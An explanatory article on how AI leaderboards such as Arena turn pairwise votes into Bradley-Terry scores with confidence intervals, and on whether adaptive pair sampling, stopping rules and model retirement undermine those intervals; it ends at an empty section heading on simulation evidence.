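# Confidence intervals for AI leaderboards built on adaptively sampled comparisons

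## How votes become scores with error bars

Arena-style leaderboards rank AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two language models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a score for each model, and the site shows each score with a margin of error. The largest such platform is Arena, which university researchers started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, at first called LMArena.

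The margins of error matter because the scores are close together. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings digest from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that in the week to November 22, 2026, the top two models on Arena's main board had 1527 and 1520 points, and the models in seventh to tenth place all had between 1501 and 1503. Whether gaps like these mean anything depends on how wide the margins are and whether Arena has computed them correctly. Textbook formulas assume that earlier votes don't affect which models are compared next, but Arena has let them do so.

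### What happens in a battle

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original rules for each comparison, which Arena calls a battle. Users bring their own questions and can keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. They can also declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

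Arena's public ranking counts only votes from anonymous battles, not votes from its side-by-side mode, in which users choose the two models by name. Since May 2026 the ranking has included battles that begin in an ordinary chat with a single model. Arena converts a tenth of such chats into comparisons between two randomly sampled models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### The Bradley-Terry model

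Raw win rates make a poor ranking, because one model may have met weak opponents and another strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for this. It gives every competitor i a single number θᵢ, its score, and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of each result:

P(i beats j) = pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that model i beats model j, log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)), equal the difference in their scores, θᵢ − θⱼ. A gap of zero means an even match, and a gap of 0.5 gives the stronger model a 62% chance of winning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Zermelo in 1929 and its standard form to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the votes determine only the differences between scores. The analyst has to fix the overall level,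 for instance by setting one model's score to zero.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the votes together, is

ℓ(θ) = Σ over pairs i < j of [ wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ ]

and the fitted scores are the ones that maximise it. At the maximum, each model's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted scores predict for it, given the opponents it met. Ties need a convention. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, a blog post by the academic group that launched the platform, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, model ties explicitly instead and report a significantly better fit to Arena's data.

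A unique, finite maximum does not always exist. If a model has won every battle, raising its score always makes the votes more probable, so the estimate increases without limit. If two groups of models have never been compared with each other, the votes contain no information about the gap between the groups. Fang and colleagues quote the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. A unique finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. A tie counted as half a win connects its two models in both directions. Where the condition fails, an analyst can add a small penalty on extreme scores, which keeps the solution finite.

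The scores on the page are rescaled values of θ. Leaderboards borrow the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In a technical post, Arena describes multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, which it calls purely cosmetic. The factor 400 applies to base-10 logarithms. The formulas here use natural logarithms, so the factor is 400 / ln 10, and one unit of log-odds is about 173.7 Elo points. Noordenbos gives the inverse, ln(10) / 400 per point. A lead of 100 points then means a 64% chance of winning a battle, and the 7 points between the top two models in November mean a 51% chance.

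### Why the platform gave up online Elo

Despite the scale, Arena no longer uses the chess method of computing ratings. That method is online: it handles one game at a time and then forgets it. After each battle,

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose that models A and B both start at 1000, that K is 32, and that each wins one of two battles. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1016 and 984. A's expected result in the second battle is now 0.546, so its defeat costs it 17.5 points and it finishes at 998.5, behind B at 1001.5. Had B won first, A would have finished ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit works on the whole batch of votes at once and uses only the win counts, so it rates the two models as equal in either case.

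In chess, this dependence on order is useful because players improve and decline, and a rating that favours recent games can follow them. But the rating keeps moving even when the player does not change, and Arena acknowledges in its technical post that the online score "never converges". LMSYS's ratings varied considerably from the start, and no value of K both steadied them and let new models climb quickly. LMSYS got stable scores by running the update through 1,000 random orderings of the votes, but it took its confidence intervals from the same runs. The intervals were too wide because they described the scatter of a single online run.

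In December 2023 LMSYS switched from Elo, the chess rating method, to the Bradley-Terry model. It reasoned that the platform holds the full history of every battle, so it doesn't need a method that players around the world can compute for themselves. It also noted that most language models stay the same after release, so ratings don't need to track changes in their performance. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings, but the Bradley-Terry intervals were better because they were visibly wider for newly added models with few votes.

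The assumption of fixed strength can fail because a company can alter a model behind its public interface without notice. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their fitted scores were 1201 and 1152, which implies a 57% win rate for the March version over the June one. LMSYS did not treat this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse, because the platform had retired the March version in the summer, so it was never compared with later models, and the users might also have changed.

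### Where the margin of error comes from

The simplest case has one new model with unknown score θ, playing n battles against opponents whose scores are already known. Let yₜ be 1 if the new model wins battle t and 0 if it loses, and let pₜ be its true chance of winning. For an estimate θ̂ close to the truth, the condition that actual wins equal predicted wins gives approximately

θ̂ − θ ≈ Σ (yₜ − pₜ) / Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

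The numerator of this fraction adds up how far each vote landed from its expected value, which is a matter of luck. The denominator is the Fisher information.

Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood falls away on either side of its peak, and so how firmly the votes hold the score in place. An even match adds 0.25 to it, the most that one battle can add. A battle that the stronger side wins 90% of the time adds 0.09, because the result was nearly a foregone conclusion. If the votes are independent of one another, the variance of the top of the fraction is also I. The variance of θ̂ is then I / I², or 1 / I, and the ordinary standard error follows:

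SE = 1 / √I

The sum of many small independent terms has a nearly normal distribution, so the range from θ̂ − 1.96 SE to θ̂ + 1.96 SE is a 95% confidence interval.

On a real leaderboard every score is unknown, so the information I is a matrix with a row and a column for each model. The diagonal entry for model i is the sum of nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) over its opponents j, where nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between i and j. The entry for a pair is −nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ). This matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian, which describes a network whose strongest links are between evenly matched models with many battles between them. Once the zero of the scale is fixed, the matrix can be inverted to get the standard errors. A model with only weak links to the rest gets a wide interval.

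The ordinary standard error relies on the Bradley-Terry formula being exactly right, since only then does the luck have variance I. The sandwich standard error drops this requirement and estimates the variance of the luck from the votes themselves:

SE = √( Σ (yₜ − p̂ₜ)² ) / Σ p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)

Here p̂ₜ is the fitted chance of winning. With many models the expression becomes A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where A is the information matrix and B is the measured variance of the luck. It is called the sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. Chiang and colleagues rely on results by Huber (1967) and White (1982), which show that in large samples the estimate has a normal distribution around the best-fitting scores, with variance given by the sandwich, even when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation.

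The bootstrap reaches the same end by brute force. From T recorded votes, a computer draws T votes at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refits the scores. It repeats this B times. If θ̂₁ to θ̂_B are the resulting scores for one model and m is their mean, the bootstrap standard error is

SE = √( Σ (θ̂_b − m)² / (B − 1) )

and the interval comes from the spread of the B scores. Chiang and colleagues compared one form of bootstrap with the sandwich in simulations and chose the sandwich, whose intervals were smaller in large samples. The public leaderboard nevertheless went on using the bootstrap until July 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates the move to a closed-form calculation to that month, and reports that the old and new intervals nearly coincided while the computing cost fell to a fraction. The company later released the code as LMArena's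 *Arena-Rank*, which computes the scores and intervals for all of its leaderboards.

### Three thousand votes

Suppose a new model has 3,000 votes and wins exactly half of its battles, all of them even matches against opponents of known strength. Each battle adds 0.25 to the Fisher information, so I = 750 and the standard error is 1 / √750, or about 0.037 in log-odds. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to 6.3 Elo points, and multiplying again by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points. The margin of error in an opinion poll is calculated the same way. For 3,000 respondents who split evenly, it is 1.8 percentage points, which corresponds to about 12 Elo points near an even match.

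| Votes | Fisher information | Standard error (log-odds) | Standard error (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.063 | 11.0 | ±21.5 |
| 3,000 | 750 | 0.037 | 6.3 | ±12.4 |
| 30,000 | 7,500 | 0.012 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |

A confidence interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. A 7-point lead is well inside the margin of error at 3,000 votes but exceeds either model's individual margin at 30,000.

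Treating the opponents' scores as known ignores the errors in those scores. Suppose the new model plays all its battles against one rival, whose score has a standard error of 2.0 points from 30,000 votes cast elsewhere. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the new model's standard error rises from 6.3 to 6.7 points and its interval widens from ±12.4 to ±13.0. If the rival also has only 3,000 votes, the interval widens to ±17.6. When the new model plays many different opponents, their errors partly cancel, so ignoring them makes less difference.

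For the week to September 6, 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reprinted Arena's scores with intervals and vote counts. A model with 2,906 votes had a published interval of ±11, where the simple formula gives ±12.6, and one with 5,125 votes had ±9, where the formula gives ±9.5. For the heavily tested models, the published intervals were wider than the formula's, at ±5 against ±4.1 for 27,189 votes and ±4 against ±2.5 for 72,099 votes.

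Ties probably account for the narrow intervals at the low end. A tie counts as half a win, which is the expected result in an even match, so it adds no random variation. If a third of the 3,000 battles in the example ended in ties, the sandwich standard error would be 5.2 points instead of 6.3, and the interval ±10. The wide intervals at the high end are most likely due to a change LMArena made in July 2025, when it began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. LMArena noted at the time that this widened the intervals. Uncertainty about the opponents widens them further, and collecting more votes for one model alone does not remove it.

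Lopsided matches also widen the interval. On the front-end coding board in the same digest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered in first place, 109 points clear of third, with 1,199 votes and an interval of ±24. With that many votes, the same formula gives ±20 for even matches and ±23 for a model that wins 76% of its battles.

### Coverage, and what the past can change

If Arena could collect its votes again many times and compute a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true score. The share that actually do is the coverage of the procedure used to compute them. Readers can't tell from a published interval whether its procedure has 95% coverage or only 80%. Coverage falls short when the intervals are too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

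Nobody knows the true scores behind real votes, so Chiang and colleagues measured coverage in simulation. They drew scores at random, generated votes from them, computed the intervals and counted how often the intervals contained the original scores. Coverage was around the intended level regardless of the number of models. They ran 20 trials for each setting, so one miss changes a model's estimated coverage by five percentage points.

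The mathematics so far does not specify how the platform chooses pairs. Adaptive sampling means choosing the next pair, or when to stop, by a rule that depends on earlier votes. A platform samples adaptively if it keeps showing whichever two models currently lead the table, or if it tests a model until its interval is narrow enough. Sampling is not adaptive if the platform gives each of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 models an equal chance in every battle, or favours new models on a schedule drawn up in advance, because neither policy uses the votes.

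Here, the past means everything recorded before a battle begins: the pairs shown, the votes cast and any random draws behind earlier choices. A sampling rule may use all of the past, but not the upcoming vote. The sampling probability of a pair is its chance of appearing in the next battle given the past. Votes can raise or lower this probability under an adaptive policy, but not under a fixed one. Human decisions can also be part of an adaptive policy. If an operator retires a model after looking at the leaderboard, earlier votes have helped to determine which battles never take place.

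The calculation behind the plus or minus 12 for the model with 3,000 votes treated the number of votes and the strength of the opponents as fixed in advance, so the information of 750 was also fixed and only the outcomes of the votes were random. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual theory treats the votes as independent once the list of comparisons is given, which assumes that the choice of comparisons did not depend on the strength of the models. Adaptive sampling violates this assumption. A lucky run of early votes can bring a model more battles, stronger opponents or an early end to its test, so the same luck affects both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction used to derive the standard error.

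## How arenas choose pairs, stop tests and retire models

Luck in early votes can affect later data only if the platform lets votes influence which battles it shows next. Arenas publish at least an outline of how they choose battles. Their rules are of three kinds. An uncertainty rule chooses the next battle where the current estimates are least precise. A score rule gives a model more battles, fewer or none based on its current leaderboard position. An age rule depends only on how new a model is or how many votes it has collected.

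Rules based on a model's score are always adaptive, because scores are computed from votes. Rules based on uncertainty are less adaptive, because precision depends mainly on the number of battles and only slightly on how one-sided the results were. Rules based on a model's age are not adaptive, because its vote count rises by one after each battle whichever model wins.

### The active rule of 2024

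Chiang and colleagues proposed an uncertainty rule in their 2024 paper on the platform. For each pair of models, a, the platform works out how much one more vote would shrink the interval around the pair's win rate. It then makes the pair's sampling probability proportional to that reduction. This is equation 9 of the paper:

Pₜ(a) ∝ √(Σ̂ₐₐ / nₐ) − √(Σ̂ₐₐ / (nₐ + 1))

Here nₐ is the number of times the pair has appeared, and Σ̂ₐₐ is the estimated variance of its votes. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is its standard error after one more battle. Suppose there are only four pairs to choose from. Two are evenly matched, and in the other two the stronger model wins 90% of the time. One pair of each type has 100 votes and the other has 400.

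| Pair | Votes so far | Standard error now (percentage points) | Reduction from one more vote | Chance of appearing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match | 100 | 5.0 | 0.0248 | 56% |
| 90–10 match | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0149 | 33% |
| Even match | 400 | 2.5 | 0.0031 | 7% |
| 90–10 match | 400 | 1.5 | 0.0019 | 4% |

A pair with four times as many votes is eight times less likely to be chosen, while a lopsided record cuts a pair's chance by only 40%. The rule therefore mostly evens out the number of votes per pair. When a pair is close to even, the exact split of votes matters little. If the first pair's 100 votes had split 60–40 instead of 50–50, its reduction would have been 2% smaller.

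In the table, Σ̂ₐₐ is the ordinary variance of a vote, p(1 − p). Chiang and colleagues first divide each vote by the pair's sampling probability and then compute the variance. This makes Σ̂ₐₐ larger for pairs the platform seldom shows, so the formula favours them more strongly. The formula also has no value for a pair with no votes, so a platform needs another rule to start with.

To measure how much equation 9 reduces the number of votes needed, Chiang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes, treated the fitted scores as the truth and generated new votes from them. They chose the pairs either at random or by equation 9. Estimating the win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random pairs and 4,400 with equation 9, which is 35% fewer. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with equation 9, which is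 less than 5% fewer.

The difference probably arises because a pair's observed win rate depends only on battles between those two models, so the estimate for a neglected pair stays imprecise until the platform shows that pair. A Bradley-Terry score uses all of a model's battles, which random pairing already supplies. Leaderboards publish scores, so the smaller saving is the relevant one for them. That saving was also measured early in data collection, at a precision of 0.3 in log-odds, or about 52 Elo points, which is far coarser than the margins on today's main board.

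The real votes in the paper came from a different rule. Chiang and colleagues report that the platform was already concentrating battles on pairs with similar performance, because their outcomes are the most uncertain. Although the aim was to reduce uncertainty, this was a score rule, because an operator can tell which models perform similarly only from earlier votes.

### Weights, thresholds and the top ten

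The platform's published policies describe different rules. The evaluation policy that LMSYS (2024) posted in March 2024 and revised that May includes no sampling weights or vote threshold. LMSYS would test a new model until its rating stabilised and then list it. It chose which models to add based on perceived community interest, a process it called "rather ad-hoc".

LMArena specified its sampling weights in a policy dated May 27, 2025. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and 1 after that. Models in the top ten by overall score had a weight of 3. The best model from each of the top ten providers had a weight of 1, to keep the battles diverse.

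The policy does not specify how the platform uses the weights to choose pairs, but the simplest reading is that it draws models in proportion to their weights. Suppose 60 models are available, of which two are new, ten are in the top ten and the other 48 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 88, so a new model would appear in about 11% of battles, a top-ten model in about 7% and any other model in about 2%.

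The weight of 5 depends on a model's age, and the weight of 3 depends on its score. A model that slips from tenth place to eleventh loses its triple weight and gets two-thirds fewer battles. On the main board in November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, much less than their margins of error. When scores are that close, chance can decide which models get triple weight.

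The two rules also interact. A new model's weight follows a fixed schedule, but its opponents depend on the current ranking, because it meets the leading models three times as often as it meets the rest.

LMArena adopted the top-ten weight to improve the user experience, not for statistical reasons. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them. The company was responding to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which reported that the platform removed fewer proprietary models and gave them more battles.

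### When a test ends

Under the May 2025 policy, a public model's test ended at 3,000 votes, or earlier if its confidence interval was narrow enough to distinguish it from the models around it. The fixed limit depended only on the number of votes, while early stopping depended on both the interval's width and where the model's score lay relative to nearby models' scores.

A new model with 1,500 votes might have an interval of about ±18 points. If its estimated score is 25 points from its nearest neighbours, the test can end, if we ignore the uncertainty in the neighbours' scores. If chance had instead put the estimate 5 points from a neighbour, the test would have continued to 3,000 votes. The policy set no minimum number of votes for stopping early, and checking repeatedly until the interval excludes the neighbours' scores raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

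After a test ended, LMArena published the score and kept collecting data on the model, showing it at a weight of 1 or 3 for at least two weeks. The stopping rule therefore mattered most for the first published score, which accompanies a launch. LMArena also committed to running each test without interruption once it had begun, barring technical problems, but developers could withdraw unreleased models at any time.

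Arena's current rules, in the April 30, 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, give no weights. A public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience, such as more battles for new or leading models. This wording still includes the old age and score rules, but outsiders can no longer tell how strong they are. Arena adds that its regression reweights the battles so that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities.

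Tests now run until the rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Arena does not define "stabilizes". The stopping rule depends on how people voted if the word means that the score has stopped moving, but almost entirely on the number of votes if it means that the interval has reached a set width. At 1,000 votes, the interval for even matches is still about ±22 points.

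The 2026 policy also requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles may therefore involve an unreleased model under an anonymous label.

An undated version of the same policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not mention new or leading models and refers only to adjustments for integrity and user experience. It is probably the later version, because it also covers Arena's agent mode, and Arena opened its agent leaderboard in June 2026.

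No entry in LMArena's changelog between the April policy and October 26, 2026, changes a sampling weight or a vote threshold, but several change which votes count. For example, an October 26 entry adds image battles from agent mode to the image leaderboard. When Arena began counting battles from ordinary chats in May, it also started to backfill such votes collected since March. Models active in that period could therefore gain votes, and their scores could shift, without any new battles. On July 12, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from July 1 onwards. The model had been on three of those boards since June 10. The entry gives no reason, so readers cannot tell whether the earlier votes prompted the decision.

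### Retirement

Retiring a model is the most drastic sampling rule because it permanently ends the model's battles. In 2024, LMSYS reserved retirement for models that had been unavailable to the public for a month. The May 2025 policy also let LMArena retire a model with at least 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered models with strictly better overall Arena scores at the same price or less. The policy does not mention the scores' confidence intervals, so on its wording a one-point lead would have been enough.

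The 2026 policy keeps both grounds for retirement but drops the thresholds. A single newer model in the series can now be enough, and "multiple" cheaper and better models replace the old figure of more than three. Arena gives these only as examples and reserves the right to retire any model. According to the changelog, a preview version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.7 Plus left the vision leaderboard on June 24, 2026, and the final version joined the same day, apparently as its replacement.

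A retired model's old votes stay in the Bradley-Terry fit. LMArena explained in August 2025 that these battles still carry information about the models that remain on the leaderboard, which reduces the variance of their scores. The retired model itself gets no new battles, so if it leaves after an unlucky run, it has no chance to recover its score through further votes.

An age rule for retirement may also depend partly on votes. The rule takes effect when a developer releases a successor, and a developer who sees a poor score may release one sooner.

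### Other arenas

Some newer platforms rely on current scores much more openly. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that inserts battles into conversations in two consumer apps. A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like a binary search. It plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. Depending on the result, the search moves to the upper or lower half, where the new model faces the middle model of that half, and so on. The search ends when the win rate is close to 50% or when fewer than three models remain in the range.

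After placement, the platform uses what Wang and colleagues call proximity sampling. It pairs models only if their current scores are within a set distance of each other, and among those it favours pairs with few battles. In simulations of 100 models with scores from 400 to 1400, where some battles fell outside the limit, the estimates were most accurate with a limit of about 150 points. In a separate calculation, compared with random pairing, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the estimated scores by 37% at 10,000 battles and by 32% at a million.

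These savings are much larger than the 5% that Chiang and colleagues found for scores, and the wide spread of the simulated models probably explains much of the difference. Two models drawn at random from a 1,000-point range are on average 333 points apart. At that gap, the stronger model wins about 87% of the time, and a battle provides less than half as much information as an even match. Among models within 100 points of each other, every battle provides at least 92% of the maximum information, so a platform gains less from choosing opponents by score when its models are close together.

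*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer. The arena first draws an agent with probability proportional to 1 / √(n + 4), where n is the number of battles it has played, so an agent with no battles is five times as likely to be drawn as one with 96. This is an age rule. The arena then applies a score rule, which favors opponents likely to give that agent a close match under the current ratings. Every eligible agent has a positive probability of being chosen in every draw. The leaderboard withholds an agent's fitted rating until it has played 30 battles, whatever the results.

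The table sorts the main rules by kind.

| Rule | Source | Kind | Depends on who won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the pair whose interval would shrink most | Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Uncertainty | Slightly |
| Weight 5 until 3,000 votes | LMArena, May 2025 | Age | No |
| Weight 3 for the top ten | LMArena, May 2025 | Score | Yes |
| Early end once the interval separates a model from its neighbours | LMArena, May 2025 | Uncertainty and score | Yes |
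| Retirement after newer models in the series | LMArena, May 2025; Arena, April 2026 | Age | Not directly |
| Retirement after cheaper, higher-scoring rivals | LMArena, May 2025; Arena, April 2026 | Score | Yes |
| More battles for new models | Arena, April 2026 | Age | No |
| More battles for leading models | Arena, April 2026 | Score | Yes |
| Test until the rating "stabilizes" | Arena, April 2026 | Undefined | Possibly |
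| Placement matches and proximity sampling | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Score | Yes |
| More battles for agents with few | Kovuru and Jannu, 2026 | Age | No |
| Prefer opponents with similar ratings | Kovuru and Jannu, 2026 | Score | Yes |

### What data the platforms release

To check or correct for these rules, an outsider needs the sampling probability of each battle. Arena and its predecessors have released a good deal of data, but the descriptions of that data do not include these probabilities.

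The first release, by LMSYS (2023), contained 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. Each record had the names of the two models, the full text, the vote, an anonymised user ID, the language, moderation tags and a timestamp. In 2024 LMSYS promised to share 20% of its votes periodically. It held back the rest to reduce the risk of developers overfitting their models to the data.

Under the May 2025 policy, LMArena was to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1 of that year, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce it. In July, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 text conversations collected between April 17 and July 25. The April 2026 policy refers only to "a fraction of the data". Arena's *FAQ* lists the available data as prompt text, voting outcomes and model pairings. Arena has also published the full history of its leaderboards, but without the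 individual battles.

Analysts can try to estimate the missing sampling probabilities from how often each pair appears. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* counts 128,287 comparisons among 53 models in the July 2025 release, an average of 93 for each of the 1,378 possible pairs. At that count, a pair's frequency has a margin of error of about 20%. The frequencies are also averages over 14 weeks, and LMArena published its new weights in the middle of that period. Under a score rule, the probabilities can change whenever the ranking does.

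The alternative is to replay the rules. For the May 2025 policy, this would require the list of available models, their vote counts, and the leaderboard at the time of each draw. Unreleased models complicate this because LMArena's policy was to label any model that had never appeared on the leaderboard as "anonymous" in released data. Arena could avoid these problems by recording each pair's selection probability when it draws the pair and including it in the released data.

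## The case that ordinary intervals remain valid

Missing sampling probabilities would matter less if the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and its intervals stayed valid under adaptive sampling, and there is a serious argument that they do. First, a given record of votes produces exactly the same fitted scores whatever the pairing rule. Second, the usual error bars are also right in large samples if the sampling meets two conditions. Chiang and colleagues rely on those conditions when they describe their sampling rule as speeding up the ranking "while retaining statistical validity".

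### Why the pairing rule drops out of the fit

The likelihood is the probability of everything on record, pairs as well as votes, as a function of the scores. For an adaptive platform it builds up battle by battle. Before battle t, the platform shows pair aₜ with sampling probability Pₜ(aₜ), which may depend on every earlier vote. The user then votes, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of that vote. Multiplying over all T battles gives

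L(θ) = [ P₁(a₁) × … × P_T(a_T) ] × [ chance of vote 1 × … × chance of vote T ]

The scores θ appear only in the second bracket. The platform calculates its sampling probabilities from recorded votes, so anyone with the votes and the platform's software could work out the first bracket without knowing θ. For a given record, that bracket is a constant, so log L differs from the ordinary log-likelihood ℓ(θ) only by a constant. The same scores therefore maximise both functions, and the curvature at the peak, which supplies the Fisher information, is the same.

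*Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs* (2019) describes this result as well documented for clinical trials that assign patients to treatments partly based on earlier patients' results. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) derives it for a family of regression models that includes logistic regression. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to that family because, as Fang and colleagues explain, it is a logistic regression whose inputs record which two AI models were compared.

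The decision to stop drops out of the estimate in the same way. Suppose one platform plans exactly ten battles for a new model, another plans to stop at the model's third loss, and both finish with seven wins and three losses. If p is the model's chance of winning each battle, the probability of this result is 120 p⁷(1 − p)³ under the first plan and 36 p⁷(1 − p)³ under the second, where 120 and 36 are the numbers of possible orders of wins and losses under each plan. Both functions peak at p = 0.7, so both platforms publish the same score.

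The result also holds for a Bayesian analysis, which multiplies a prior distribution over the scores by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The rescaling cancels any constant factor, so the posterior distribution is the same as under a fixed design. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, Mercer's 2026 guide to a software package for ranking texts with an AI judge, shows the approach in practice. The software favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, and it periodically fits a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to all the results so far. It stops when the estimates reach a reliability of 0.90 and have barely changed since two refits earlier. The model has terms for a judge that prefers whichever text comes first and for occasional random choices, but none for the pairing rule or the stopping rule.

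### From the likelihood to the error bars

A likelihood with the same peak and curvature is not enough to make the interval valid, because the ordinary standard error assumes independent votes, and adaptive sampling makes them dependent.

Independence turns out to be more than the calculation needs. For one new model playing opponents of known strength, the slope of the log-likelihood at the true score is

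S = Σ (yₜ − pₜ)

Statisticians call this slope the score function, where "score" does not mean a model's rating. Each term is the surprise in one vote, the actual result minus its expected value. Given the past and the current pair, the surprise averages zero because pₜ is by definition the average result of that battle. A running total with this property is a martingale. The classic example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler can choose each stake after studying all earlier rounds and still has no expected gain. The platform's choice of opponent corresponds to the gambler's choice of stake.

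The variance of S is the sum of the variances of the separate surprises, as it would be for independent votes, and that sum is the average value of the Fisher information I. The variances add because, for any battle s and later battle t, the surprise in s is already fixed when t begins and the surprise in t still averages zero, so the product of the two averages zero. *Asymptotic Properties of Covariate-Adjusted Adaptive Designs* uses the same martingale property in its proofs about clinical trials.

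To get an interval, S must also have a nearly normal distribution. The martingale central limit theorem guarantees this in large samples if no single vote dominates the total and the accumulated information I settles to a non-random amount. The second requirement, called the stability condition, addresses the worry that chance could affect both the numerator and denominator of S / I. If I would be almost the same however the votes fell, chance can affect only the numerator, and θ̂ is nearly normal around θ with variance 1 / I.

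The argument assumes that, given the past, a vote depends only on the two models' scores. In May 2026 LMArena reported that this assumption had failed in battles that began as ordinary chats, because votes favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. With these biases, the expected result of a battle depends on the conversation before it, and the differences between actual and predicted results no longer average zero. LMArena added a term to the fit for each bias, which repairs the argument to the extent that the terms describe the biases correctly.

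Filtering votes can also move the average surprise away from zero. In July 2025 LMArena reported that it was removing about 10% of submitted votes because their prompts recurred too often, and fewer than 4% because users had tried to make a model reveal its identity. These removals depend on the prompts, so the surprises in the remaining votes should still average zero. Since September 2025 the company has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. That filter depends on the votes themselves, so it could shift the average, although the Bradley-Terry formula would describe the targeted votes poorly anyway.

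### Where the 2024 paper uses the two conditions

Chiang and colleagues invoke the theorem for win rates, before they turn to scores. For each pair a, they estimate how often the second model beats the first by

q̂(a) = (1/T) Σ Hₜ / Pₜ(a), summed over the battles in which pair a appeared

where Hₜ is 1 if the second model won and 0 if it lost. Dividing by the sampling probability makes up for pairs that the platform seldom shows. They then state that q̂ is asymptotically normal under "appropriate regularity conditions", and refer to the martingale central limit theorem in Durrett's textbook on probability. In their version, the first condition holds if Pₜ(a) always stays above some floor ε. The second holds if Pₜ(a) converges to a limiting value.

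The floor matters because a win counts for 1 / Pₜ(a) in the sum. With 50 models and equal chances for all 1,225 pairs, each win counts for 1,225. If a pair's probability fell to one in a million, a single win would count for a million and could dominate the sum. A floor caps every vote at 1 / ε, so any one vote becomes negligible as T grows. Convergence matters because the variance of one battle's contribution is q / Pₜ(a) − q², where q is the true win rate. Since q is fixed, the average variance converges if the sampling probability does.

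Chiang and colleagues do not show that their active rule meets either condition, or that the platform's earlier sampling did. Nor do they extend the theorem to the Bradley-Terry scores, which is the step readers most need because the published leaderboard consists of those scores. Their formula for the scores divides each vote by P(a) with no time index, as if all the battles were drawn from one fixed distribution. For the error bars, they use the bootstrap and the sandwich estimator instead of the theorem.

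The step is plausible. In an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit, a surprise is never larger than 1, so no single vote can dominate once the information is large. The floor instead ensures that every model keeps accumulating battles and stays linked to the others. The stability condition must still hold, now for the whole information matrix.

Regression theory contains results of this kind. *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response* (2019) studies a procedure that places each new observation where current estimates suggest it will add the most information. The maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the truth whichever reasonable estimates are used to place the observations, and under further conditions they are asymptotically normal. *Sequential estimation for covariate-adjusted response-adaptive designs* (2011) cites older theorems by Lai and Wei, by Chen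 and colleagues, and by Chang that assume only that the design is adaptive.

These results do not transfer to a leaderboard without further work. In the 2011 paper, each treatment has its own parameters and its own estimate, whereas a battle affects two scores directly and all the others indirectly. The regression theorems also keep the number of parameters fixed as the data grow, but a leaderboard keeps adding models. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, let the number of competitors grow and prove that estimated score differences are asymptotically normal, given a balancing condition. They assume, however, that the list of comparisons is fixed in advance or that each pair enters it independently at random, so earlier votes do not influence the list.

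### The evidence from simulation

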